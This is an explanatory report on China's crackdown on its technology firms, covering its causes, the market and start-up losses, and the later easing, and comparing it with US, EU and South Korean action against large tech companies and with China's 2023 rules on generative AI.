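American sanctions on the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE had convinced Chinese leaders that dependence on the United States was dangerous. A new American law could also force Chinese companies off US exchanges unless they allowed stricter audits, which raised the question of what information they might have to hand over.

This explains Didi's case better than any other. It does not explain Ant's, because Ant was about to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The Shanghai exchange had created a special market to get Chinese technology companies to list at home, and Ant would have been its greatest success. An official who thought only about competition with the United States would have let the offering go ahead.

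#### Hard technology

Beijing ranks "hard technology", such as chips, batteries and AI, above consumer internet services. An adviser to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, argues in the DigiChina forum that the wish to develop these fields helped drive the crackdown. Alibaba and the search company Baidu did increase their investment in chip design and AI. Venture capital investment in Chinese technology also reached a record in 2021, the most intense year of enforcement, so the state had not turned against technology in general.

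These facts show that companies and investors adapted to the state's preferences, but not that officials planned the crackdown to produce that result. Taking money from Alibaba is also an indirect way to finance a chip factory, especially when Alibaba might build chips itself. Officials more likely saw investment in hard technology as a benefit of measures they wanted for other reasons.

### Was it one crackdown?

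Part of the disagreement comes from treating everything that happened as a single policy, which several DigiChina contributors object to. The Leiden lecturer points out that robotics, chips and business software were nearly or completely unaffected, and that officials continued to praise platform companies in their plans. An analyst at the consultancy Trivium China calls the crackdown a collection of separate reforms that officials grouped under the slogan "disorderly expansion of capital" only after the crackdown had begun. A fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute separates the gaming and tutoring measures, which the fellow attributes to Xi's political ideology, from attempts to solve problems that every country has with technology companies.

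The objection is right about motives. The NPPA limited children's gaming and the PBOC restricted Ant for different reasons. But the objection does not explain why policies with different origins all became urgent within a year. A change of attitude among top leaders, followed by agencies competing to respond, explains the timing without assuming a master plan.

If the actions against Ant, Alibaba, Didi and the game companies all followed from one change in the leadership's attitude, they are closer to a single decision to accept heavy losses, which four agencies carried out in their own ways. The episode would then be weaker evidence of China's willingness to discipline its leading firms than four separate decisions would be.

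## What did the crackdown cost, and why did it ease?

Investors in China's leading technology companies lost more than US$1 trillion on paper between late 2020 and mid-2023. Venture capital funds and founders pulled back from industries where the big platforms operated. Beijing began to ease in March 2022, during a stock market rout and an economic slowdown, but it kept most of its new laws and powers.

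### Market losses

Several news organisations put the loss in market value at US$1 trillion or more, but they counted different companies from different starting dates. TechCentral measured from the share price peak of February 2021, as did The Citizen, which published Bloomberg data. *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023), a Reuters report published by Inquirer Business, measured from the halt of Ant's listing.

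| Source | Companies | Period | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCentral | Tencent, Alibaba, Kuaishou, Meituan | February 2021 to later that year | Over US$1 trillion |
| The Citizen | Tencent, Alibaba | February 2021 to March 2022 | Over US$1 trillion |
| The Citizen | All companies in the Hang Seng Tech Index | February 2021 to March 2022 | US$2.1 trillion |
| Inquirer Business | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu, JD.com | November 2020 to July 2023 | About US$1.1 trillion |

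The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks technology shares in Hong Kong, reached its record three months after the authorities stopped Ant's listing, while SAMR was already investigating Alibaba. Losses measured from that peak can therefore include the loss of gains made after the crackdown began.

The size of Didi's loss depends even more on the starting point. Its shares sold for US$14 in the listing, which valued the company at US$68 billion, and fell to US$8.06 on 23 July 2021, according to NBC Washington. That is a loss of about US$29 billion in just over three weeks. The loss was about US$42 billion from the first day's opening price of US$16.65, which Business Insider reported. The figure of US$38 billion for the first month lies between the two. In mid-September Free Malaysia Today's *China's crackdown wipes hundreds of billions off top companies' values* (2021) still put Didi's loss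 at about US$37 billion. By then Alibaba had lost more than US$400 billion since Ma's speech, and Tencent and Meituan had lost US$347 billion and US$154 billion since their February peaks.

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. When the price falls, every share loses value, including those nobody sells. The state doesn't receive the money, and the company can keep operating. The price reflects what investors expect the company to earn and how risky they think it is, so it can recover if they change their minds. Market value also leaves out harm to people other than shareholders, such as employees who lose their jobs, and benefits such as a merchant's freedom to sell on several sites.

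The crackdown did not cause all of the fall. Covid lockdowns depressed Alibaba's sales and disrupted its deliveries, and the slowdown cut into Tencent's advertising revenue, as Fortune (2022) reported. Investors also feared that Chinese companies would have to leave American exchanges.

*Regulating big tech in China*, an event study by the economist Shan Zhao, reports that Alibaba's shares did 8.5% worse than expected from the wider market's movement over seven days when SAMR opened its antitrust case. An index of Chinese internet companies fell by 52% between February 2021 and March 2022. One week at one company is not directly comparable with a year across a sector, but the gap suggests that investors were reacting to much more than antitrust enforcement. Shares in Alibaba's rivals rose when the investigation began, so other investors gained some of what Alibaba's shareholders lost.

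Foreigners bore part of the cost. Uber owned about 12% of Didi, and that stake lost about half of its US$9.4 billion value in less than a month. Uber's losses did little direct harm to the Chinese leadership, but they gave foreign investors a reason to avoid the next Chinese company that sought their money. The trillion-dollar figure is a better measure of the damage to investors than of what the state was willing to give up.

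### Investment and new companies

*Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2025), a paper in Management Science, found that restraining dominant companies hurt smaller ones, which might have been expected to benefit from having less to fear. In industries close to the big platforms, monthly investments fell by 22.66% and the number of new companies by 17.37% relative to other industries, according to the researchers' summary, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*.

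The study compared the 12 months before SAMR's platform antitrust guidelines of 7 February 2021 with the 12 months after. It covered 168 industries. In 41 of these, at least one of six platform companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan and JD.com) had its main business, a subsidiary or a stake in a large start-up or listed company. This exposed group included ride-hailing, video games, fitness apps and second-hand sales. The other 127 served as controls.

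The researchers left out investments by the six platforms themselves, because the guidelines restricted those directly. They also left out industries that the government had long supported under its manufacturing plan, Made in China 2025.

Like the study of the tutoring ban, the paper used difference-in-differences. Its conference version, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023), gives the averages for one industry in one month.

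| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
| New companies, exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New companies, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

Subtracting the change in the other industries from the change in the exposed ones gives the difference that the researchers attribute to the policy:

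Investments: −0.35 − 1.34 = −1.69

New companies: −3.01 − (−1.91) = −1.10

The published percentages come from a regression that also adjusts for each industry's usual level and for seasonal patterns, so they cannot be calculated directly from these averages. But the averages show that the relative decline in investment came mostly from growth in the other industries, where investment rose by 35% while it hardly fell in the exposed ones. The number of new companies fell in both groups, and more steeply in the exposed one.

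Most of the relative decline in investment came from the earliest funding rounds. The researchers attribute the decline to uncertainty about regulation. A fund that backs a new company has to guess what regulators will allow years later, when the company is large enough to attract their attention. After February 2021, investors could no longer be sure which ways of growing or making money would remain acceptable. The researchers found little sign that funds had moved the money abroad. Founders adapted too, and new companies in the exposed industries were less likely to resemble the big platforms.

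Start-ups in these industries lost more funding than the 22.66% reflects, because the platforms were also cutting their own investments. Tencent reduced its stake in JD.com from 17% to 2.3% in December 2021, and ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department the following month.

The pandemic might explain part of the result. Lockdowns in 2020 pushed people towards online shopping, games and classes, and investors may have rushed into those industries and then lost interest. But in the study's data, the two groups moved together in the months before the guidelines and separated afterwards. The data end before the lockdowns of spring 2022.

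The property slump would distort the comparison only if it hurt the exposed industries more than the others. It may have, because most of the exposed industries sell to consumers, who tend to spend less when their homes lose value.

The closing of American stock exchanges to Chinese companies probably also affected the exposed industries more, because consumer internet companies had often listed there. But Beijing restricted those listings after Didi went public in mid-2021. In the first six months after the guidelines, most of which came before the Didi review, investment was already about 28% lower relative to the controls.

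A harder problem is that investors may have moved money from the exposed group to the control group. If a fund backs a business software company instead of a game developer, investment falls in the first group and rises in the second, so the method counts the move twice. Beijing's preference for hard technology encouraged such moves, and leaving out the Made in China 2025 industries removes only part of the effect. The estimate may therefore overstate how much investment China lost overall.

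The study also cannot separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the rest of the crackdown, since Alibaba's fine, the Didi review and the tutoring ban all came within the following 12 months. In the conference version, leaving out six education industries reduced the estimated relative fall in new companies from about 17% to 14%.

China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law had a similar effect on investors. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) compared China with other countries before and after the law passed. The number of venture deals in internet and software companies fell by more than 8% after the law passed and by more than 11% after it took effect. Early-stage deals again fell most. This makes the uncertainty explanation more credible, because the law unsettled early investors without a crackdown on the scale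 of 2021.

Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote *High Wire*, sees few if any benefits from the crackdown and thinks it strengthened the position of the established companies (*Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*). The evidence on start-ups supports her view for the first year, but it does not cover existing rivals and merchants, who could benefit from the end of exclusive deals even if no new company entered the market.

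### The disputed start-up figures

A far larger fall has attracted more attention. Olcott (2024) reported in the Financial Times that the number of start-ups founded in China dropped 98%, from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, according to the data company IT Juzi. Jason Ma (2024), in *China's startup scene is dead as investors pull out*, repeated the figures and added that only 260 had been founded in 2024 by September.

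IT Juzi records only a selection of new companies, and it often learns of them late. *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (Xu, 2024) describes how IT Juzi's founder, Wen Feixiang, publicly called the reported figures inaccurate as a measure of all start-ups. The Financial Times later added a note explaining that the figures covered a selective group of start-ups linked to venture capital.

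The delay in recording companies makes recent years look worse than they were. By September 2024, IT Juzi had had about six years to find companies founded in 2018, but less than two to find those founded in 2023. Its coverage is also narrow. For the two years from February 2020, Rong and colleagues found 7,484 new companies in its database and 19,196 in that of a competitor, Jingzhun. Using both databases, they found a fall in new companies in both groups of industries. Late recording may explain some of that fall, but it should affect their comparison between the groups less, if the delays were similar in both.

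Another data company, Rhino Data, gave Xu very different figures.

| Measure | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups in IT Juzi's database | 51,302 | 1,202 | −98% |
| All new companies (Rhino Data) | 6.8 million | About 10 million | About +48% |
| Companies that received private equity investment (Rhino Data) | About 19,800 | 12,666 | −36% |

The count of all new companies is too broad because it includes small businesses that would never seek venture capital. The number that received investment is the most useful of the three measures, and it suggests a serious decline, but one far smaller than 98%.

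Much of that decline had causes other than the crackdown. Jason Ma cites figures showing that fundraising peaked in 2017 for yuan funds, three years before the authorities stopped Ant's listing, and in 2022 for dollar funds. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou found a sharp drop in venture deals in late 2018, soon after the trade war with the United States began. In KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda*, observers name the separation of the American and Chinese economies as the biggest cause.

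As foreign investors left, the state became the main source of money. Three executives told Olcott that, by their estimate, state-run funds supplied about 80% of the capital in the market. Managers of these funds are cautious because they have to explain any loss of public money. Some state investors want guaranteed returns of 6% to 8% a year. An executive at one fund said it required founders to put up their house and car, and had turned down a profitable, growing company because its founder refused. These terms make it hard to invest as venture funds normally do, expecting most investments to fail and a few to succeed greatly.

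### How Beijing eased

Officials were still tightening the rules in January 2022. That month, nine central agencies issued a 19-point notice on platforms, covering finance, monopolistic practices and tax (He and Cheng, 2022, *Guideline set to regulate China's platform economy*).

The tone changed two months later, when Liu He called an emergency meeting of his financial committee on 16 March. Share and house prices were falling, bond markets were under strain, and investors were worried about a Covid outbreak and the war in Ukraine, according to Central Banking's *Liu He intervention helps calm Chinese markets*. Hong Kong's technology index had fallen 65% from its peak.

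According to the account published by China's State Council, the committee told the agencies to finish rectifying large platform companies "as soon as possible" and to make regulation "standard, transparent, and predictable". It also called for both "red lights" and "green lights", so that companies would know what they could and could not do.

Share prices rebounded at once. Chandler (2022), in *China's economic pledge stoked investor euphoria*, reported that analysts were already wondering whether Xi had really changed course. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, expected officials to continue the regulation but carry it out better.

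Further signals followed that spring. The Politburo called for "normalized supervision" of platforms, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2022), and the central bank promised to supervise their financial activities regularly. Liu He publicly backed the platforms in May. In *Beijing vows support for platform economy*, the consultancy China Policy interpreted this as support with continued regulation. China Daily's *'Green lights' for healthy digital economy* (2022) reported that in October the head of the state planning agency promised to publish examples of "green light" investments to show supervisors how to avoid holding companies back.

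In July 2023 the PBOC announced that platform companies had corrected most of the main problems in their financial businesses, and that regulators would now concentrate on the industry as a whole instead of on particular companies. Days later the state planning agency praised Alibaba and Tencent for their contribution to innovation. The retreat from the draft gaming rules that winter also suggested that officials did not want to frighten investors again.

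Xi made the most visible gesture on 17 February 2025, when he met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Jack Ma and the heads of Tencent, Huawei and the carmaker BYD attended. Officials who had kept their distance from Ma since 2020 could now see that the leadership accepted him, but the meeting gave companies no new legal protection.

The Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May 2025, went further. It was China's first law devoted to private business, and it promises private companies equal access to markets and restricts arbitrary fines and seizures of property. Fear of arbitrary fines by local authorities was one reason a founder gave Nikkei Asia in 2024 for serving only foreign markets. The law also affirms the Party's leadership over the private economy, and companies must rely on courts that are not independent of the Party to enforce their new rights.

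### The controls that remained

When the government eased the crackdown, it lifted restrictions on particular companies but kept most of the general rules, including the security review for large platforms that want to list abroad. Companies also needed clearance from the China Securities Regulatory Commission to list abroad. WeRide, a self-driving car company, postponed its American listing in 2024 after its clearance expired and had to wait for a new one.

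The state gained influence inside some companies through special management shares, which are small stakes with board or veto rights. A state-backed fund or company usually buys them in an important Chinese subsidiary that holds the licences or runs the service, so the listed parent's ownership doesn't change. Zhang says these shares give the government more control over content moderation and other business decisions.

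The social media company Weibo disclosed one such deal to its investors. In April 2020 a state-owned company paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1% of Weibo's main Chinese operating company, and received one of three board seats and a veto over some content decisions. A year later a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and also received one of three board seats. The Weibo deal came before the crackdown, so the state did not invent these shares to replace it, but they suit a period of easing because a director can object privately before the company acts, without alarming investors as a public investigation would. Little public evidence shows how often state-appointed directors have used their powers.

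### Had the state won, or was the cost too high?

One explanation for the easing is that the state had achieved what it wanted. Zhang judges that by 2022 the regulators were among the crackdown's biggest beneficiaries, with more power and prestige than before. Platforms had largely given up exclusive deals, Ant was restructuring, and leading founders no longer criticised regulators in public. The remaining controls support this explanation, since a government that considered the whole crackdown a mistake would probably have repealed more of them.

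The timing suggests instead that the economy prompted the easing. In March 2022 much of the regulators' work was unfinished. The CAC had not completed Didi's case, the NPPA was not approving any games, and Alibaba had two more years of supervision ahead. The companies' conduct had not obviously changed since the nine agencies tightened the rules in January, but the markets had collapsed. Levine and Li (2022), in *ASPI Note*, describe the meeting of 16 March as a reaction to falling share prices and rapidly worsening growth expectations. According to a summary by CCAS, an Indian research centre, the official report of the meeting stressed that development was the Party's top priority.

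Shareholders' losses alone did not change the policy. Shareholders in Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan had lost about US$900 billion by September 2021, but the authorities then fined Meituan and continued the licence freeze for another seven months. They changed course when housing, bonds and growth were also in trouble.

Beijing probably eased when it did because of the economy, and the companies' obedience determined which restrictions it could relax. The CAC could let Didi register new users once Didi had delisted from New York and accepted its fine. The NPPA could approve games again once thousands of companies had connected to the national identity system. Neither agency had to give up its powers, and the PBOC did not have to let Ant return to its old way of lending. The leadership was willing to let China's most valuable private companies suffer enormous losses for more than a year, but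 it was much less willing to risk wider economic damage.

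## How do democratic governments restrain their own large technology firms?

The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, two weeks before the Shanghai exchange stopped Ant's listing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, sued Facebook (now Meta) in December, the same month SAMR raided Alibaba. The Justice Department won its case and the FTC lost. At the end of November 2026, both cases were on appeal, and neither company had paid a fine or sold a business because of them.

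### The case against Google

Google paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default. Like Alibaba's exclusive deals, these contracts kept rivals away from the customers they needed to grow. After a trial in late 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a company to keep a monopoly by means other than competing on merit. Mehta (2025) noted in his remedy ruling, *United States v. Google LLC*, that the contracts had been in place for more than a decade.

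The Justice Department and a group of states wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser at once and, under certain conditions, its Android phone software later. Judge Mehta refused both on 2 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). He wrote that the government had "overreached", because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints, as quoted in NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors*. But he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to give competitors information about its search index and some user data, and to supply them with search results and ads.

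Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025 and gave his reasons in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025). He had refused to ban all payments for default placement because a ban would probably hurt other companies. He had also rejected a demand for advertising data because the government had not shown how sharing it would increase competition.

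The order took effect on 3 February 2026, but by May Google had not had to share any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). A technical committee still had to work out licence terms, privacy safeguards and which companies qualified. Koenig (2026) reported in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that in November the committee was advising the court on whether AI companies could receive Google's search results without using them as the basis for a chatbot's answers.

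Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling. Perlman (2026) reports in *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban* that the government has asked the same court to consider the payment ban that Mehta refused to impose. The court could therefore remove the remedy or make it stricter.

### The case against Meta

The FTC approved Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued in 2020 to undo them. It argued that Facebook had bought both companies to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends.

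Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint in 2021 because it didn't include enough facts to support the claim that Facebook held a monopoly. He let a revised complaint go ahead in 2022 and held a trial of more than six weeks in spring 2025. He ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube and had no monopoly. The FTC had sued under a law that only lets it stop violations that are happening or about to happen, so it had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial. By then, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching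 videos, largely short ones by strangers that closely resemble those on TikTok and YouTube.

The FTC appealed in January 2026, arguing that Boasberg should have decided whether Meta had a monopoly at the time the agency sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). If the FTC is right about the law, it may have lost because the litigation took five years. Boasberg wrote that it might once have made sense to treat social networking as a separate market. But he had already doubted the FTC's market definition in 2021, so the agency might have lost an earlier trial too.

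The D.C. Circuit will hear arguments in both the Google and Meta cases in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

### How long the cases took

| | Alibaba | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case opens | 24 December 2020 | October 2020 | December 2020 |
| Decision on whether the company broke the law | 10 April 2021 | 5 August 2024 | 18 November 2025 |
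| Time to that decision | 107 days | About 45 months | About 59 months |
| Penalty or order | Fine on the same day | Final judgment on 5 December 2025, after about 61 months | None |
| Appeal | None | Hearing in January 2027 | Hearing in January 2027 |

SAMR reached its decision on Alibaba in 107 days, or about three and a half months. The decision on Google took about 13 times as long, and the decision on Meta about 17 times as long. The real gap is wider, because the 107 days included most of SAMR's investigation, while the American agencies had investigated before they sued.

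China looks much slower when enforcement is timed from the first complaint. JD.com complained about Alibaba's exclusive deals in 2015, and regulators took more than five years to fine Alibaba. That is at least as long as the Google case took from filing to final judgment. Most of the delay in China came before regulators opened a case, while American agencies took time to sue and then had to wait for the courts as well.

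### What the courts gained and lost by taking longer

A trial lets a company challenge the government's evidence before an independent judge. In the Meta case, several of the FTC's arguments failed. The agency said Meta's high profits showed that it had a monopoly, but its experts had not checked whether better advertising technology, risky investments or good management explained the profits. It also said that users' falling opinion of Facebook and Instagram showed that the apps had got worse, but the Meta executive who ran the opinion surveys testified that they mainly measured the company's reputation. Scores had risen, for example, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth.

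Alibaba's lawyers could likewise have argued in court that the company's market share was falling, not fairly stable as SAMR claimed. They would probably still have lost, but a judge would have had to address the argument.

Because the case took so long, Boasberg also had evidence that did not exist when the FTC sued. He could look at what people did when Meta's apps went down in 2021 and when TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025. If people turn to one app when another is unavailable, the two probably compete.

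In the Google case, AI chatbots became a serious rival to search engines between the ruling on liability and the hearings on the remedy. Mehta therefore extended the order to cover AI products, and the two sides disagreed over how to define them. The government's definition was broad enough to include AI features in Google's photo and email services, while Google's could have left out some of its future AI products. Mehta narrowed the government's definition to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of subjects. An agency acting alone might have reached the same wording, but it would have had less reason to look for faults in its own draft.

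When the government is right that a practice is illegal, delay increases the harm to the company's rivals. Suppose the practice costs them US$100 million a month. They would lose about US$350 million during a 107-day case and about US$6 billion during a 61-month case. Some rivals may close before the court rules, and a later order cannot bring them back.

Courts also guard more against punishing an innocent company than against clearing a guilty one, because the government has to prove its case. A guilty company can therefore escape if the evidence is thin. The burden on the government is lighter once it has proved a violation. At that stage, Mehta resolved remaining doubts about the remedy in the government's favour, although he still required evidence for each measure.

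### Five differences between the two systems

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | Federal agencies, states and private companies | Regulators, usually after a signal from the leadership; private companies can also sue |
| Who can stop it | A judge, or whoever brought the case | The regulator or the leadership |
| What evidence the public sees | Long opinions that cite testimony and documents | A detailed decision on Alibaba, a short announcement on Didi, nothing on the game licence freeze |
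| How errors are corrected | Appeals | Mostly changes of policy |
| How companies resist | Lawsuits, lobbying and minimal compliance | Lobbying on general rules, and rarely in court |

#### Starting and stopping a case

No single American official decides whether a large technology company faces a lawsuit. Colorado and other states brought their own case against Google, which federal judge Amit Mehta heard together with the Justice Department's. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules.

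Antitrust cases against US technology firms are hard to stop for political reasons. The Meta case continued under three administrations, as Tech Policy Press noted, and so did the Google case. A president can press the Justice Department or the FTC to drop or settle a case, but cannot order a state such as Colorado or a company such as Epic to do so. In Epic's case against Apple, the Justice Department supported part of Apple's latest appeal, according to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*, but could not end the dispute.

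In China, JD.com's 2017 lawsuit against Alibaba did not force the regulator to act. Once the country's leaders wanted action, no outside body could stop it. The agencies eased off together in 2022, when the leaders wanted calm.

#### Correcting errors

American appeals courts have overturned important decisions about technology companies. In 2001 the court that will hear the Google and Meta appeals agreed that Microsoft had broken antitrust law but reversed the order to break up the company, as the California Lawyers Association recounts. Mehta relied heavily on that ruling when he decided what to do about Google.

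China can correct a mistake much faster than democratic governments can, as the NPPA did when it dropped its draft rules on game spending after about a month. But when a regulator treats a company unfairly, this kind of correction helps only if the company's problem also worries the leaders.

#### Resisting

American companies keep contesting rulings after they lose. In 2021 the judge in Epic's case against Apple ruled for Apple on nine of ten claims but ordered it to let developers offer customers other ways to pay. Apple then allowed links to outside payment pages but charged fees of up to 27% on purchases made through them. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt for evading the order. The Supreme Court of the United States (2026) has scheduled Apple's appeal for 11 January 2027, more than six years after Epic sued.

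Google has taken a similar approach to its own order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in late 2026 Google told the court that the government's plans for carrying out the remedy went further than Mehta had intended. The objection may be justified, but Google also benefits from the delay. Alibaba accepted its fine at once and ended the exclusive deals, so SAMR changed the company's behaviour much sooner than the American courts changed Google's or Apple's.

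### Fines on foreign companies

The European Union restrains American technology companies more often than the American government does. Its Digital Markets Act sets special duties for the largest platforms, which the law calls gatekeepers. In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, used the law to fine Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its store. It also fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying for a subscription and letting the company combine their personal data for advertising, as described in Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*. The law required Meta to also offer a less personalised version.

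Meta's fine was about US$234 million, or 0.15% of the US$161 billion it earned from advertising in 2024, while Alibaba's was 4% of its domestic sales.

These fines are weak evidence of whether a democracy would discipline its own champions, because Apple's and Meta's shareholders and tax payments are mostly outside the EU. European governments risk retaliation from Washington, but they are not weakening a company that they count on for national strength.

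Governments of all kinds find it easier to act against foreign companies. In 2020 India banned TikTok, which was owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024 the US Congress gave ByteDance about nine months to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, just before the deadline, which shows that independent courts can decide quickly when a law sets a date. China has blocked many foreign internet services since the 2000s, which, Zhang notes, protected the companies that Beijing later punished.

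The American cases against Google and Meta are therefore better evidence of a democracy's willingness to restrain its own firms than the European fines are. In both cases, the government risked weakening companies that bring the United States revenue and global influence, and successive administrations continued the litigation.

### South Korea's case against Kakao's founder

South Korean prosecutors went further than the American agencies by trying to send a technology founder to prison. Kim Beom-su founded Kakao, which runs KakaoTalk, a messaging app that millions of South Koreans use every day. In February 2023, Kakao was competing with HYBE to take over the music company SM Entertainment. HYBE offered SM's shareholders 120,000 won a share. Prosecutors accused Kim of having Kakao and its associates buy SM shares to keep the market price above that offer, so that shareholders would not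 sell to HYBE. HYBE withdrew, and Kakao won control of SM.

Prosecutors sought a 15-year prison sentence and a fine of 500 million won for Kakao founder Kim Beom-su. The Seoul Southern District Court acquitted him, Kakao and its entertainment subsidiary on 21 October 2025, according to KBS World's *Kakao Founder Acquitted of Stock Manipulation in SM Entertainment Acquisition*. Almost the only evidence of a conspiracy came from a former Kakao Entertainment executive whom the court did not find credible, as Segye Ilbo's *‘SM엔터 주가조작’ 혐의 카카오 김범수 2심도 무죄* reported.

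The Seoul High Court upheld the Kakao founder's acquittal on 20 November 2026. It reasoned that any purchase can move a share price, and that treating every such purchase as a crime could expand criminal liability without limit (The Korea Times, *Founder's acquittal expected to accelerate Kakao's restructuring*, 2026). The verdict became final a week later, when prosecutors decided not to appeal (The Korea Times, *Kakao founder's acquittal finalized as prosecutors decide not to appeal*, 2026).

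The case hurt Kakao even though the courts acquitted its founder. After the first acquittal, the company said that the investigation and trial had lasted two years and eight months and had slowed its response to market changes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kakao hails founder's acquittal from stock manipulation charges* (2025). Kakao had an obvious interest in saying so, but The Straits Times' *Court upholds Kakao founder's acquittal of stock rigging charges*, a Bloomberg report, also describes the prosecution as an obstacle to Kakao's efforts to reinvent itself.

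Kim faced a long prison sentence, but he defended himself in two courts and remained influential at Kakao. Jack Ma was not publicly charged with a crime, but he had no realistic way to challenge the halt of Ant's share offering.

The prosecution shows that South Korean officials were willing to pursue the founder of a leading domestic company. It is weaker evidence that they would restrict such a company's main business, because the charges concerned one takeover battle in which the rival bidder was also Korean.

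### Is the contrast overdrawn?

The Alibaba case looks more like an American antitrust case than many accounts of the crackdown suggest. SAMR used an established law and published its reasons, and the company could have appealed. Between the Alibaba and Google cases alone, the main differences are that SAMR reached its decision faster and no court tested it.

American officials can also pressure companies without going to court. In August 2025 President Donald Trump called for the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel to resign. About two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government a stake of roughly 10% in return for subsidies, most of which it was already due to receive. Trump also repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok law while he negotiated a sale. A company that needs subsidies, export licences or government contracts may decide, as Alibaba did, that it would lose too much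 by fighting in court.

Settlements can also bring large penalties without a trial. Meta agreed to pay US$5 billion, nearly twice Alibaba's fine, in a privacy settlement that dates from 2020. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* that Meta was still contesting the FTC's authority over that settlement in November 2026. An American company can agree to a settlement and later ask a judge to limit how the government uses it.

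The contrast is much stronger in what regulators can do before they have proved a violation. The CAC could restrict Didi, and the NPPA could freeze game licences, without asking a court. To restrict a company while a case is pending, the FTC has to persuade a judge to issue a preliminary injunction. Google and Meta kept signing up users throughout their cases.

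## Has China disciplined its own AI developers?

China has restricted its AI developers in several ways, but it is not known to have ordered a laboratory to stop or slow the training of a more capable model. Its measures up to November 2026 mostly concern what chatbots say, how they affect users, where data goes and what foreigners can obtain. The clearest case of discipline is the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

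### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final version, *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), was issued with six other agencies and took effect on 15 August. If a service offered to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC. The filing describes the algorithm's type and use and includes the company's own assessment of it.

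The security assessment is largely about content. The Measures ban content that incites subversion or separatism and require services to uphold "socialist core values". Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.

The agencies had "significantly" revised the draft, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Most of the important changes favoured developers.

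| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Security assessment before release | All public services | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| After a model produces banned content | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
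| New fines where existing laws set none | Up to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change to the training data rule mattered most for getting products to market. No company can guarantee that everything in a data set taken from much of the internet is true, so a strict reading of the draft could have kept every large chatbot from the Chinese public. Narrowing the assessment requirement probably helped less, because most popular chatbots can influence opinion and so still need an assessment.

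The exemption matters more for the most capable models. A laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything under these rules. The CAC gets involved when the public gains access, after training is finished.

Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese regulators have been deliberately lenient on AI to help domestic firms compete with American and European ones. In her view, the rules offered the public little protection and signalled to investors that the state supported the industry. She also warns that leniency could let problems build up until an accident happens, much as her account of the platform companies would predict.

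The changes to the draft support her view, as does the slow progress towards a general AI law. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work on one. In August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official was still saying that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

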